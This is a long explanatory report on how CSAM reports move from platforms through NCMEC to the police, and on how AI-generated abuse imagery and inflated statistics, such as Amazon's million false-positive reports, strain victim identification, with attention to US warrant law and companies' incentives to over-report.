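# How AI-generated abuse imagery and fake evidence strain investigators looking for real victims

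## How does a reported image lead to the rescue of a child?

Police and child-protection bodies use the term child sexual abuse material (CSAM) for images and videos showing the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child. Each genuine file records a crime against a real child, and police often have the file before they know who the child is, where the child lives or whether the abuse is still going on. Tracing the child from the file is specialist work that investigators call victim identification.

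Offenders now also use generative AI, software that produces pictures, video or text on request, to make or alter such material. Some AI CSAM depicts children who do not exist, and some is made from photographs of real children. All of it reaches the same hotline analysts and detectives who search genuine files for children in danger, and their time is limited. Content moderators, fact-checkers and courts have a related problem with faked news footage and evidence, but in child protection a wrong judgment can leave a child with an abuser.

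In the United States, federal law requires online companies to report suspected CSAM, once they become aware of it, to the CyberTipline, which the nonprofit National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) opened in 1998. American platforms have users around the world, so the CyberTipline serves many other countries too. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, 77% of that year's reports concerned users outside the US, 9% concerned users inside it, and the rest had no known origin.

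The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, 1.5 million of them with some link to generative AI. The reports contained 61.8 million files, including 29.4 million images and 26.3 million videos. In 2023, it received 36.2 million reports containing 105.7 million files, according to NCMEC's *CY 2023 Report to the Committees on Appropriations* (2024). The drop is weak evidence about how much abuse occurs, because platforms can report only what they can detect. NCMEC warned in the same document that end-to-end encryption, which hides messages from the company carrying them, might eliminate up to 80% of its reports.

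### Detection and labelling

When someone uploads an abuse image to a social network, the company's software may match the file to a list of known CSAM, or a moderator may come across it. US law requires the company to report such material if it finds it, but not to search for it. In the EU, the legal basis for companies to search for such material voluntarily lapsed on 3 April 2026, and in July the Council of the EU announced its return until April 2028, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. During an earlier gap, which began in December 2020, reports to NCMEC concerning EU countries fell by about 58%.

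The company then fills in a CyberTipline report. A useful report contains the image, details of the user's account and some clue to a location. More than 2,000 companies have registered to report, but just over 300 submitted any reports in 2025, and five of them sent more than three quarters of the total.

NCMEC's software compares the attached file with files that staff have already labelled, using a method called hash matching. A hash is a value that an algorithm computes from a file's contents. Identical copies have the same hash, so a computer can match them without anyone looking at the picture. With the algorithms MD5 and SHA1, any change to the file produces a quite different hash. Two other tools, PhotoDNA and Videntifier, also match files that look the same but differ slightly, for example because someone resized one of them. Among the files that companies sent in 2023, NCMEC counted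 50 million distinct images and videos by MD5 and 33.6 million by visual matching, so about a third of the apparently distinct files were near-copies of others.

Matching saves so much work because old material keeps circulating. One child's images have appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions to NCMEC over 20 years. NCMEC found that 48% of the images and 28% of the videos companies reported in 2025 were unique; the rest were repeats. Once an analyst has labelled a file, the system detects later copies, so staff can focus on newer imagery. NCMEC also shares a file's hash with platforms after its analysts have reviewed the file at least three times. By the end of 2025, it had shared 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies.

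Hash matching can recognize only files that somebody has already examined, and no improvement in the algorithms will change that. A photograph that an abuser took last night and a picture that an AI model produced last night are both missing from the hash list, so hash matching cannot help investigators tell them apart.

An NCMEC analyst has to view an unknown file and record the type of content, the child's estimated age range and details such as violence or the presence of an infant. If nobody at the platform has opened the file, US search rules can keep NCMEC from opening it too. Analysts labelled more than 14.6 million files in 2025. The labels help police with triage, the decision about which reports to look at first, later or not at all. NCMEC also identifies cases where a child may be in immediate danger, using warnings from platforms, internal alerts and its own reading of chats and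 files. It escalated more than 53,000 such reports in 2025, or about one in every 400 reports.

### Referral to the police

NCMEC makes every report available to law enforcement. It classes a report as a referral if the company supplied enough information for police to act on, and as informational if the company supplied too little or the image is viral and people have reported it many times.

For 2025, NCMEC gives more than 18.8 million referrals and more than 4.5 million informational reports, which together exceed the 21.3 million reports it received by about two million. Double counting is the likely reason. One report can go to several agencies, for instance when the offender and the child live in different places, and NCMEC notes that such a report enters the total of each jurisdiction concerned. But double counting may not explain the whole gap, since the agencies' totals exceeded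 the reports received by less than 1% in 2023 and by roughly 9% in 2025. It is safest to treat the two figures as counts of hand-offs to police, so dividing either of them by 21.3 million does not give a share of reports.

Inside the US, most reports go to one of the dozens of Internet Crimes Against Children (ICAC) task forces. *Challenges in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah, 2024) draws on interviews with 66 people at platforms, NCMEC, police agencies and civil society groups to sketch a detective's morning at a task force. Eight new reports have come in, on top of several urgent ongoing investigations. The detective has to decide whether to investigate each new report, hand it to local police or close it. The interviewees broadly agreed that officers have too little time for all the reports that merit attention, and that some children stay in abusive situations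 as a result.

Sometimes the account details are enough for police to find a suspect and, through the suspect, the child. In other cases they lead to someone who only shared a picture that another person took, perhaps on another continent, and the picture itself is then the best evidence of where the child is.

### Searching the image for the child

Platform reports are only one source of such pictures. Members of the public also send material to national hotlines, and police recover it from seized phones and computers, according to *What is victim identification* by INHOPE, the international network of hotlines. American police forces can send what they recover to NCMEC's Child Victim Identification Program, which had a staff of 30 in 2024. NCMEC's *2025 Impact Report* lists more than 6,230 requests for the year, containing 27.7 million images and videos, an average of about 4,400 files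 per request.

Specialists first need to know whether anyone has already found the child. They group images of the same victim or victims into a series and check the series against shared databases. The check saves effort and spares children who are already safe another visit from the police. In 2024, NCMEC's *Briefly*, a policy paper on victim identification, put the number of series showing unidentified children at more than 40,400.

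When a child is unidentified, the analyst notes the abuse and then concentrates on everything else in the image. *Innovation*, an article from the international police organisation INTERPOL, lists useful clues such as bedding, clothing, a wallpaper pattern, a name on a diploma on the wall, a speaker's accent, and the camera's serial number in the file's metadata. Harmless pictures from the same collection can be as useful as the explicit ones. An investigator from the right region may immediately recognise a brand or landmark that a foreign colleague would need hours to identify.

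A small detail in a photo can lead police to victims, as a Dutch case shows. A man in the US sent a photo to an undercover agent in Boston, who uploaded it to INTERPOL's database. An investigator in the Netherlands noticed a stuffed toy in the picture and recognised it as Miffy, a rabbit that many Dutch children own. According to Euronews (2017), this clue led police to Robert Mikelsons and helped them identify more than 100 victims. Mikelsons received an 18-year sentence for abusing dozens of babies and toddlers.

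The database in that story, the International Child Sexual Exploitation database, held over six million images and videos by September 2025. Police in one country can upload a series, and colleagues elsewhere can compare it with their own cases or answer questions about it on a forum. INTERPOL (2026) credits the database with helping to identify 65,181 children and 26,840 offenders in 75 countries since 2011. Nearly 5,800 of those children were identified in the first seven months of 2026, or about 27 a day, roughly twice the average INTERPOL gave a year earlier.

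Europol, the EU's police agency, brings specialists to The Hague twice a year for a two-week task force. In April 2026 a group of 34 went through more than 317 datasets, tentatively identified 12 children and sent 204 leads to national police, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol identifies 12 children amid over 300 exploitation datasets analysed* (2026). The September session identified 18 children and established the whereabouts of 147 victims, according to The Brussels Times' *European police identify 18 child victims of sexual abuse* (2026). The April count of 12 understates the results, because national police continue to work on the leads afterwards. The total number of victims identified since 2014 rose by 70, from 1,190 in April to 1,260 in September. Europol also publishes pictures of objects from unsolved cases and asks the public where they come from. Anonymous tips of this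 kind have identified 31 victims.

Survivors whom NCMEC consulted caution against setting older files aside for newer ones, because a child in an older picture may still be suffering abuse years after police first saw it. Cold cases do lead to rescues. HSToday's *INTERPOL and International Law Enforcement Arrest 60 in Child Abuse Operation* reports that police in nine countries of the Americas identified and rescued 65 children during a year-long INTERPOL operation that gave particular weight to reopening them. Specialists therefore still need to work on the backlog of unidentified series, and anything else that takes up their time leaves less for it.

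### Where AI-made files fit in

All of this assumes that the picture shows a real child in a real room. With AI CSAM, that may be fully true, partly true or not true at all, and what investigators should do depends on which.

If software generated the whole scene, there is no child in it to rescue, and any time an analyst spends tracing the wallpaper or bedding is wasted. The report may still matter because the person who made or kept the file may be a danger to children around them, but that is a reason to investigate the suspect rather than the details of the image.

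Other files begin as ordinary photographs of real children, which someone then alters to make them sexual. NCMEC is tracking cases across the US, often involving classmates who used "nudify" apps. In Britain, hundreds of under-18s who reported nude or sexual imagery of themselves said it was fake or manipulated, according to *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the UK's hotline for such material. The abuse shown in these pictures never took place, but the children are still harmed. The child needs support and the removal of the image, and police need to know who made it. The setting in the picture may not help police find the child or the person who made the image.

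Offenders also use AI to rework existing abuse imagery of known victims into new content. Such a file can look like evidence of fresh abuse, when the child in it may have been safe for years or may now be an adult. If the file is new, its hash will match nothing, so it may reach an analyst as unknown material. The analyst can then use the shared databases to recognise the victim and confirm that he or she is safe. Offenders could rework images of many victims in this way. Of the more than 35,620 victims police have identified to date, NCMEC counts 3,591 whose images offenders still actively trade.

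The most dangerous case for a rescue is a recording of real abuse in which software has replaced the victim's face. The face is normally among the best clues, but here it will match a different child or no one. An examiner who finds traces of AI in the file will be right about the face, but the room, the voices and the camera's serial number may all be genuine, and a child nobody has found may be living in that room. NCMEC's description of offenders manipulating existing abusive imagery could include this case but doesn't single it out, and how common it is remains unclear.

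## How much AI-generated abuse material reaches investigators?

Two organisations, NCMEC and the IWF, regularly publish counts of AI CSAM. NCMEC counts reports with some link to generative AI, whether or not they contain an AI-made picture. The IWF counts individual images and videos that its analysts have viewed and judged to be AI-generated. NCMEC's numbers are far larger and get most of the press coverage, but they are much harder to interpret.

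NCMEC began tracking AI-related reports in January 2023. Its web page *Generative AI (GAI)*, which staff revise from time to time, lists 4,700 such reports for 2023 and 67,000 for 2024. NCMEC has published two totals for 2025. *The Work Never Stops* (2026), a blog post from 31 March, gave more than 1.5 million, but by August the web page gave "more than 400,000". The difference of about 1.1 million matches the number of reports from a single Amazon account.

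### Amazon's million reports

Amazon scans material from the public web for known CSAM before using it to train AI models, and it removes and reports any matches. In 2024 the company set up a separate CyberTipline account, Amazon AI Services, for these reports. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn calculated that the account averaged 84 reports a day in 2024 and more than 2,000 a day in the first half of 2025. The full-year 2025 total of 1,098,047 reports implies an average of nearly 4,000 a day in the second half.

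NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that Amazon's reports left out the file, its hash and any explanation of where or how Amazon had found the match. In a statement to Engadget for *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon said it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that it would not have enough information to act on, because the data came from third parties. It said it filed these reports through a separate channel, which kept them from diluting the better ones it filed elsewhere.

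False positives are another problem. *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), The Star's reprint of a January 2026 Bloomberg investigation, reported an Amazon spokesperson's statement that the company had deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold", which led to a high percentage of false positives. Tools that match near-copies measure how similar two files' hashes are, and whoever runs the tool sets how similar they must be to count as a match. A loose setting catches more altered copies of abuse images, but also more pictures unrelated to abuse. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had learned of the false positives only a week earlier.

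The scale of the error came out in April, after Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked Amazon about its reporting. Amazon (2026) replied that human reviewers had confirmed 4,376 of the 1,098,047 matches as CSAM and found the other 99.60% to be false positives. Amazon retracted those 1,093,671 reports and gave NCMEC the web addresses of the confirmed material where it had them. According to an Amazon transparency page, the retractions cut the company's total for the year, across all its services, from 1,120,171 reports to 26,500.

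A tool can be right about almost every file it checks and still produce results like these. Amazon says it scanned billions of items. If the number was two billion, the tool wrongly flagged about one in every 1,800. Known CSAM is so rare in ordinary web data that even this small error rate produced 250 times as many false matches as true ones. Companies usually guard against this by having a person check each match before they file a report, and Amazon already does so for its photo-storage service, Amazon Photos. For the training data, people reviewed the matches only after Amazon had filed the reports. If Amazon had reviewed them first, NCMEC would have received 4,376 reports from the account instead of more than a million.

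Amazon has since added filters to its scanning, and NCMEC noted significant improvements in the account's reports in early 2026. But the 2025 total of 21.3 million CyberTipline reports includes the retracted ones. Without them, it would be about 20.2 million. The previous year's total was also above 20 million, so much of any apparent growth may come from Amazon's false matches.

### The "Generative AI" checkbox

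Amazon said none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. It was looking for copies of existing abuse images. But for six months, much of the press and some lawmakers took the reports as evidence of large numbers of AI-generated abuse images.

The confusion began with the form that companies fill in, which has one checkbox for AI, labelled "Generative AI". NCMEC's technical documentation gives the box a narrow meaning: "The file contains content that is believed to be Generative Artificial Intelligence." But Pfefferkorn and colleagues learned from interviews with companies and NCMEC that a ticked box can refer to an AI-made image, a user's typed request for one, a user's attempt to upload a known abuse image to an AI tool, or an abuse image found in training data. A company can explain which it means in a free-text field, but one that files thousands of automated reports a day may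 well leave the field empty.

In July 2025 the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports from companies in the first half of the year, 380,000 of them (78%) from Amazon. The headline was "A.I.-Generated Images of Child Sexual Abuse Are Flooding the Internet". The next day, the newspaper ran a correction saying the figure also included attempts to create such material. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* pointed out that the correction was also wrong, because most of the reports came from the vetting of training data. A press release for a Senate bill later cited the article as evidence that AI-generated material was proliferating.

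Pfefferkorn put much of the blame on NCMEC, which designed the form and had known for at least a year that companies used the box inconsistently. In autumn 2025, NCMEC published a blog post that described an "alarming increase" in AI-related reports without breaking the number down. Pfefferkorn argued that Congress cannot make sound policy or judge NCMEC's funding needs from a number that most readers misunderstand, and urged NCMEC to let companies state exactly what role AI played in each report.

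NCMEC replied that it was early in a multi-year project to modernise its reporting systems, partly to allow more detailed reports. But it said companies decide almost entirely for themselves what to include, so the usefulness of even a well-designed form would depend on what they chose to enter. Amazon had entered very little: "They choose not to give detail."

The reply is convincing about the false positives, because NCMEC could not have spotted them in reports that contained neither the file nor its hash. It is less convincing about the misleading total. Amazon filed these reports through an account it used only for them, and if Amazon's version of events is right, NCMEC had known since 2024 that they came from scanned third-party data. NCMEC could therefore have listed the account separately in July 2025, as it did the following March, without waiting for a new form. Pfefferkorn also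 criticised Amazon, which could have cleared up the matter at the start by briefly explaining what it was scanning and how loosely.

Pfefferkorn concluded that there had never been a massive increase in AI CSAM and that there were very few reports of it. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, had told Bloomberg much the same about AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon. The numbers only partly support this. Without Amazon, there were still about 105,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025, more than the 67,000 for all of 2024. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, filed 75,000 of those 105,000, so a change in one company's practices could again change the total substantially. Whether 105,000 is a small number depends on what the reports were about.

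### What the remaining reports contain

NCMEC sorted the 2025 reports by the role AI played, and all the figures are minimums. The March blog post and the May 2026 version of NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* have the same breakdown, and the August version differs in only two places.

| Role of AI in the report | March and May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services reports | 1.1 million | not mentioned |
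| CSAM that companies found in training data | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI CSAM | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Users uploading a file with a text prompt to try to generate AI CSAM | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Users applying AI to a CSAM file without a text prompt | 145,000 | 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Role of AI unclear | 133,000 | 200,000 |
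| Stated total | 1.5 million | 400,000 |

In the May version, the categories other than Amazon's add up to about 330,000, which leaves some 70,000 reports unaccounted for. In August the "unclear" category grew by 67,000, bringing the sum to about 397,000, close to the new total. NCMEC seems to have moved the leftover reports into that category when it removed Amazon's. The new total is the better guide to how offenders use AI, but NCMEC doesn't explain on the August page why it is 1.1 million lower than the previous total.

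Half of the 400,000 reports contain too little information for NCMEC to tell how AI was involved. In its main report on the 2025 data, NCMEC highlights a narrower figure of more than 182,000 reports of offenders possessing, generating or attempting to generate AI CSAM. This figure combines three categories of 7,000, 30,000 and 145,000 reports. The largest, about 80% of the total, covers people who applied AI to a CSAM file without typing a prompt.

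NCMEC describes users in this large category as people who "alter or manipulate" CSAM files in the blog post and "engage or alter" them on the web page. Neither wording makes clear how often the tool produced a new abuse image. These reports could still be valuable to police, since a person who uploads an abuse image to an AI tool possesses that image and may have others. But they concern existing material as much as AI. Only the category of 7,000 plainly concerns finished AI CSAM. The number of AI CSAM reports in 2025 could therefore be 7,000, 182,000 or 400,000, depending on the definition.

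AI CSAM is a small category, but it can include children whom police need to reach. NCMEC knows of more than 275 identified direct victims of AI CSAM from 2024 and 2025. In many of these cases, the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them.

Growth rates based on these totals are even less reliable than the totals. Childlight, a research institute on child safety, calculated a rise of more than 8,400% from the 4,700 reports of 2023 to the 400,000 of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026). With the earlier total of 1.5 million, the rise would have been nearly 32,000%. Childlight cautions that reporting practices can make reports appear to surge.

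The counts for earlier years also have problems. The 2023 count was bound to be low because NCMEC added the option to flag files as AI-generated only in October of that year. In 2024, Amazon AI Services filed 30,759 reports. If Amazon flagged those as AI-generated as well, they make up 46% of that year's count of 67,000, which NCMEC has not restated.

### Files that the IWF's analysts have seen

The IWF's numbers avoid the checkbox problem because an analyst has viewed and classified every file. In 2025 its analysts recorded 449,298 images as showing child sexual abuse, of which 4,586, or 1%, were AI-generated, according to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. The share was higher for videos, at about 5%. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos* gives 3,443 AI-generated videos out of 63,682 in 2025, compared with 13 AI-generated videos in 2024.

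These AI-generated videos may take up a disproportionate share of investigators' attention. The IWF placed 65% of them in Category A, the most severe class under UK law, compared with 43% of other criminal videos. A team that reviews the most severe material first will therefore find a larger share of AI-generated videos at the top of its queue than in the queue as a whole.

AI images and videos together came to 8,029 in 2025, which the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reported as a 14% increase on 2024. That implies about 7,000 items in 2024, all but 13 of them images. AI images therefore fell by about a third in 2025, while AI videos rose from 13 to thousands.

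Offenders may have moved from images to video, or analysts may have come across fewer large collections. The IWF sometimes finds large sets of AI images of the same child, so a few such finds can noticeably change a total of several thousand. Analysts may also have missed more of the AI images. They used to look for an overly polished appearance, but in 2025 they found that this no longer worked because many AI images had become as grainy and badly lit as ordinary photographs.

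Analysts found 6,310 AI images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). But 2025 was a low year. If the second half of 2026 matches the first, the year's total will be about 12,600, which is 2.8 times the 2025 figure but only 1.8 times the 2024 figure.

Pandey gives the 2025 total as 4,512, while the IWF's own data page has 4,586. The most likely explanation is a routine correction, because other IWF totals for 2025 have changed by similarly small amounts. In January, The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) gave 3,440 AI videos and 312,030 confirmed reports of all kinds. The IWF later put the videos at 3,443, and its *Annual Report 2025* has 311,610 confirmed reports. The difference of 74 images does not match any category on the data page. Excluding the 180 grids,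 which are single images made up of several smaller ones, would lower the total to 4,406. The 4,586 already excludes the 81 AI images that the IWF classed as "prohibited", a separate legal category for non-photographic material. Using 4,586 as the baseline would change the increase only slightly, from 40% to 38%.

### Why the counts may be too low

AI-generated files that analysts don't recognise could matter far more than these corrections. An IWF analyst needs some positive sign that a file is synthetic before recording it as AI-generated. According to Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’: AI fuels surge in extreme child abuse imagery, report finds* (2026), these signs include obvious mistakes in the picture and a victim's statement that it is fake. Sometimes the file's metadata names the software that made it. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) adds that analysts can often recognise an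 AI image only because they know the victim and know the scene never happened.

A convincing AI image of an unfamiliar child, with no visible errors and no metadata, has none of these signs, so it will probably be counted as a photograph in the statistics. The IWF can do its job without knowing whether an image is AI-generated, because UK law treats AI images that are indistinguishable from photographs as photographs, and the IWF adds both kinds to the same lists for blocking and removal. But police need to know in order to decide whether to search for the child.

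As AI images improve, a larger share of them will go unrecognised, so the IWF's count could stay flat or fall while the true number rises. Analysts could also wrongly count a genuine file as AI-generated if they mistake a clumsy edit or a compression fault for a sign of AI. The IWF's figures don't show how often either mistake occurs.

British children's reports of faked images of themselves are useful evidence because they do not rely on an analyst to spot the fake. Under-18s made 420 such reports in the first half of 2026 through Report Remove, a service that blocks intimate images from appearing online, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). That is about twice the 2025 rate. Some of the images may come from ordinary editing software, and greater awareness of the service could explain part of the rise,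 but the increase fits the IWF's finding that AI images became more common in 2026.

### The share of AI files in the queue

NCMEC also counts files, and that count is easier to compare with the IWF's than its count of reports is. Its staff categorised more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between January 2023 and December 2025, many more than the companies had flagged. Even if all 158,000 had arrived in 2025, they would have been only about 1% of the 14.6 million files that analysts labelled that year.

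NCMEC's material comes mostly from American platforms, while the IWF's comes from its own searches and from reports about the web. Both put the AI share at around 1%, though the IWF's share was higher for videos. Because their sources differ, this agreement is fairly good evidence that recognised AI files were still a small part of the material reaching them in 2025. The evidence for rapid growth is also good, and the rise in AI videos from 13 to 3,443 is too large to be explained by a change in counting.

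There is still no reliable total. The two counts can't simply be added, because their sources overlap, they cover different periods, and neither includes what police find on seized phones and computers. Both also depend on someone recognising a file as synthetic. Judging by the 2025 figures, an unfamiliar image probably still shows a real child, though analysts can be less sure of that than they were a few years ago.

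## Why can investigators not skip the weak reports?

Reports to the US system were getting too little attention well before AI could produce convincing abuse imagery. The CyberTipline received 1.1 million reports in 2014, 10.2 million in 2017, 21.8 million in 2020 and 36.2 million in 2023. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) found that this growth was linear, rather than an "explosion" of CSAM, and came largely from the rising number of social media accounts. Even so, it had left NCMEC close to being overwhelmed.

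*The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024), the full Stanford study based on the 66 interviews, explains why detectives can't safely drop their weakest leads, as an overloaded team normally would. Two reports may each describe one person uploading one abuse image. One may lead nowhere and the other to a child whom the uploader is abusing now, but an officer couldn't tell from the reports which to investigate first.

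A report of a single uploaded image led to the arrest of five people, including a man who was selling his own son for abuse. An officer told the researchers that many big cases come from single-file reports with the lowest priority rating. Many of these reports now go uninvestigated, but a former officer recalled routinely investigating them when there were fewer, and catching sophisticated offenders who had made a single mistake.

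No one knows how often a weak report conceals a child in danger. Estimates of the share of US reports that lead to an arrest range from 5% to 7.6%. One task force officer estimated that 3.8% of the 2022 reports in his state led police to rescue a child or help one who was being blackmailed over nude images. Interviewees tended to think that full investigation would uncover hands-on abuse in more than 5% of reports. A task force could test this by fully investigating a random sample of reports, but it would have to take detectives off other cases.

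### Eight reports in one morning

Grossman and colleagues describe an imaginary morning in which the first two of a detective's eight reports each concern a single image posted on a social network. The detective recognises both images, which are decades old, and knows that the children in them are now adults who have received support. The uploaders' names are probably false. Reports like these rarely lead to anything, but occasionally the uploader is abusing a child. The detective looks at them for a few minutes, unsure whether either is worth pursuing.

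The third report contains a new video of the abuse of a very young child. The detective searches it for clues to the uploader, then notices that the username, bobthecat4, is almost the same as one in a report from another platform a few weeks earlier. It is the same person, and the detective has already passed that case to local police, so he or she has spent half an hour on a duplicate. NCMEC has begun to link reports that share similar identifiers, but police forces use many different case-management programs, and some may not display the links.

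Three more reports contain the same meme, a picture of a nude child that people share as a joke. The office receives hundreds of reports of it every year, and the child does not need rescuing. Closing these three reports takes 15 minutes, and at that rate closing 300 would take 25 hours.

If a company ticks the "Potential Meme" box on the reporting form, NCMEC marks the report as informational and US police can ignore it. Companies often leave the box blank, sometimes because a slight change to the picture keeps their software from recognizing it. They may also disagree with NCMEC about what is illegal. One platform kept reporting a meme as CSAM after NCMEC told it that the picture did not qualify.

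Nobody at the company has opened the file in the seventh report, so the detective gets a search warrant to be safe, opens the file and finds the same meme again. The last report contains a chat in which someone has tricked a child into sending a nude image and is now demanding money. The child lives in the detective's state, so local police can support the family. The offender is almost certainly in West Africa, where the detective can do little.

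The detective has found one child who needs help but still hasn't decided what to do about the two old images. More complete forms would have saved most of the time spent on memes, and better links between reports would have exposed the duplicate. To tell the first two reports apart, the detective would still need outside information, such as whether an uploader's internet address has also shared CSAM on peer-to-peer networks. NCMEC could add such data, but Grossman and colleagues found that it lacked the technical staff to do so quickly.

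### Files that police may need a warrant to open

The seventh report requires a warrant because of the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable government searches but does not generally bind private companies. Once a company has searched a file on its own initiative, police may repeat that search without a warrant, but they may not go beyond it. For example, an officer may look at a picture that an employee has already looked at. The same limits apply to NCMEC, because a federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that it counts as a government body or agent.

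Courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file that only a computer has checked. In July 2026 the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit ruled that a hash match counts as a private search, so police don't need one. Google adds a hash to its list only after an employee has viewed the file, according to *CA11*, a legal blog's post on the decision. The court reasoned that an officer who opens a matching file is virtually certain to learn nothing significant beyond what Google already knew. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits take the same view.

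The Second, Fourth and Ninth Circuits require a warrant. They have compared an unopened file to a sealed envelope, and they reason that an employee viewing one person's copy does not remove another person's privacy rights in theirs. In 2024 the Second Circuit accepted that a match may well give police grounds for a warrant, but held that it does not replace one. Bloomberg Law's *Cloud File Search Needs Warrant, Circuit Says in Widening Split* (2026) reports that the Fourth Circuit's March 2026 ruling concerned files in a private Google Drive account.

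Lower courts and state courts have also split. Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Eastern District holds that investigators violated 4th Amendment* (2025) describes a federal ruling that investigators needed a warrant and could not rely on having acted in good faith. In January 2026, Wisconsin's highest court reached the opposite result in the case of Michael Gasper, whose 16-second video Snapchat had flagged automatically. Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly awaited decision, SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026) recounts that nobody at Snapchat or NCMEC had watched the video before police did. Gasper asked the US Supreme Court to take the case that April, according to the docket of *Michael Joseph Gasper, Petitioner v. Wisconsin* (2026).

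The argument against requiring a warrant is strongest for exact copies. In Gasper's case, NCMEC had matched the video to "visually similar files", which is a looser test. Amazon's million false matches show how badly a loose test can fail. A newly generated AI image matches nothing on the list, so the more permissive courts' reasoning probably does not cover it unless an employee has looked at it first. Grossman and colleagues expected a wave of such unique images to make the CyberTipline's problems much worse.

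Where the law is unclear, investigators tend to get a warrant, because a court may otherwise exclude the evidence. Some federal investigators get one even when the company has ticked "File Viewed by Company", because they suspect that some companies tick the box if anyone has ever viewed a copy of the image. One officer glanced through a tracking system and estimated that about half the reports had the box ticked.

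None of the investigators the researchers asked had heard of a judge refusing such a warrant. Some task forces now apply for these warrants in batches that cover hundreds of unrelated reports. The warrant requirement protects users whose files a computer has wrongly flagged, but it weeds out few reports, and officers have to wait longer to see that a file is a meme. Companies could avoid the problem by having staff view every file before reporting it, but that would expose many more moderators to traumatic images.

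Until 2024, police could also lose evidence to these delays. Companies were required to keep reported material for only 90 days, and a report could easily take that long to pass from NCMEC to a task force, a local officer and then a judge. The REPORT Act of 2024 extended the period to one year and let companies keep material longer to combat child exploitation (Pfefferkorn, 2024, *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*).

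### Why companies report too much

A company that knows of CSAM on its service and fails to report it risks a fine, which was $300,000 when the Stanford researchers did their interviews. The fine is now up to $850,000 for a first violation and up to $1 million for each later one, according to a brief in the Gasper case by the advocacy group Project for Privacy & Surveillance Accountability (2026). A company that reports a harmless picture faces no comparable penalty.

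Suppose a moderator finds an explicit image of someone who could be 17 or 22. If the company doesn't report it and the person turns out to be 17, the company may have broken the law, so it reports the image. "It's best to over-report, that's what we think," an employee of one platform told Grossman and colleagues, and then asked them whether that was right. Detectives complained of receiving many reports of images that plainly showed adults.

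Bad publicity can push companies to fix poor reporting. NCMEC names companies whose reports mostly lack the information police need. One company on its list for 2022 admitted it had been automatically submitting many files that its AI tool had mistaken for CSAM. NCMEC had already emailed the company about the problem, but the email was so polite that the employee who dealt with it missed how serious the problem was. The company investigated only when it learned it would appear on the list. The list was a crude measure at first, since 11 of the 36 companies on it had sent six reports or fewer. NCMEC has since limited it to companies that send at least 100.

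The REPORT Act also requires companies to report child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children, which they could previously leave out. Both can be harder to recognise than an abuse image. One platform employee called trafficking reports "highly subjective" but thought failing to report was much riskier than misreading the signs. The Act lets NCMEC publish guidance on what to look for, which may help, but the broader duty and higher fines will probably still lead to more borderline reports.

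Police and NCMEC cannot simply tell companies which reports to stop sending. If the government directs a company's searches, a court may treat the company as a government agent and throw out the evidence. NCMEC has therefore avoided giving written guidance on what makes a report useful. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, published a free guide to reporting in July 2024.

NCMEC must pass every report on to police, and police can be sued over how they handle one. In Washington State, local police arrested the foster parent of abused children six months after a task force received a report. The two police agencies and the state settled the resulting lawsuit for $10.5 million. Some local departments have since left the task force network, partly to avoid such liability, though its total membership has grown since 2016. When a department leaves, the task force takes over its reports and may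 never get to them.

### Meta's reports in court

Facebook and Instagram, both owned by Meta, filed 29.3 million reports in 2023, 81% of all reports from companies. New Mexico sued Meta that December, and the quality of these reports became an issue at the trial in early 2026. *New Mexico jury hears about child sexual exploitation on Meta Platforms* (Hughes, 2026) covered the testimony of NCMEC's Fallon McNulty, who had written to Meta in 2023 that its reports lacked credibility with law enforcement.

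McNulty said Meta had reported the same viral images and memes "over and over again", and had reported hacked accounts with only the original owner's details, which led police to the wrong person. She testified that about two thirds of ICAC units were declining Meta's tips at the time because of their poor quality. New Mexico officials called many of the tips "trash", according to Hughes and Dinzeo (2026), in *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial*.

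Both statements come from one side's witnesses in a lawsuit, and neither gives the share of Meta's tips that were useless. NCMEC's counts are only a rough check because they cover all companies. NCMEC sent the task forces 908,762 reports in 2023 and classified 670,491 of them, or 74%, as actionable. That share may be too high, since the files NCMEC could not open probably include some unmarked memes.

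Officers disagree widely about how many reports are unusable. One local officer told Grossman and colleagues that 90% of the reports he received were "garbage", even though his task force had already filtered them. Another, in a well-resourced department, thought very few were impossible to act on. A large team can sometimes find leads in a report with little detail that a small team would have to close.

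Meta's head of child safety policy, Ravi Sinha, testified that federal law was to blame when the company sent too many potentially useless tips. This fairly explains the memes, because the law has no exception for illegal images shared as a joke. It does not explain the missing details, which are up to the company. The law did not prevent Meta from marking memes or noting that an account appeared to have been hacked.

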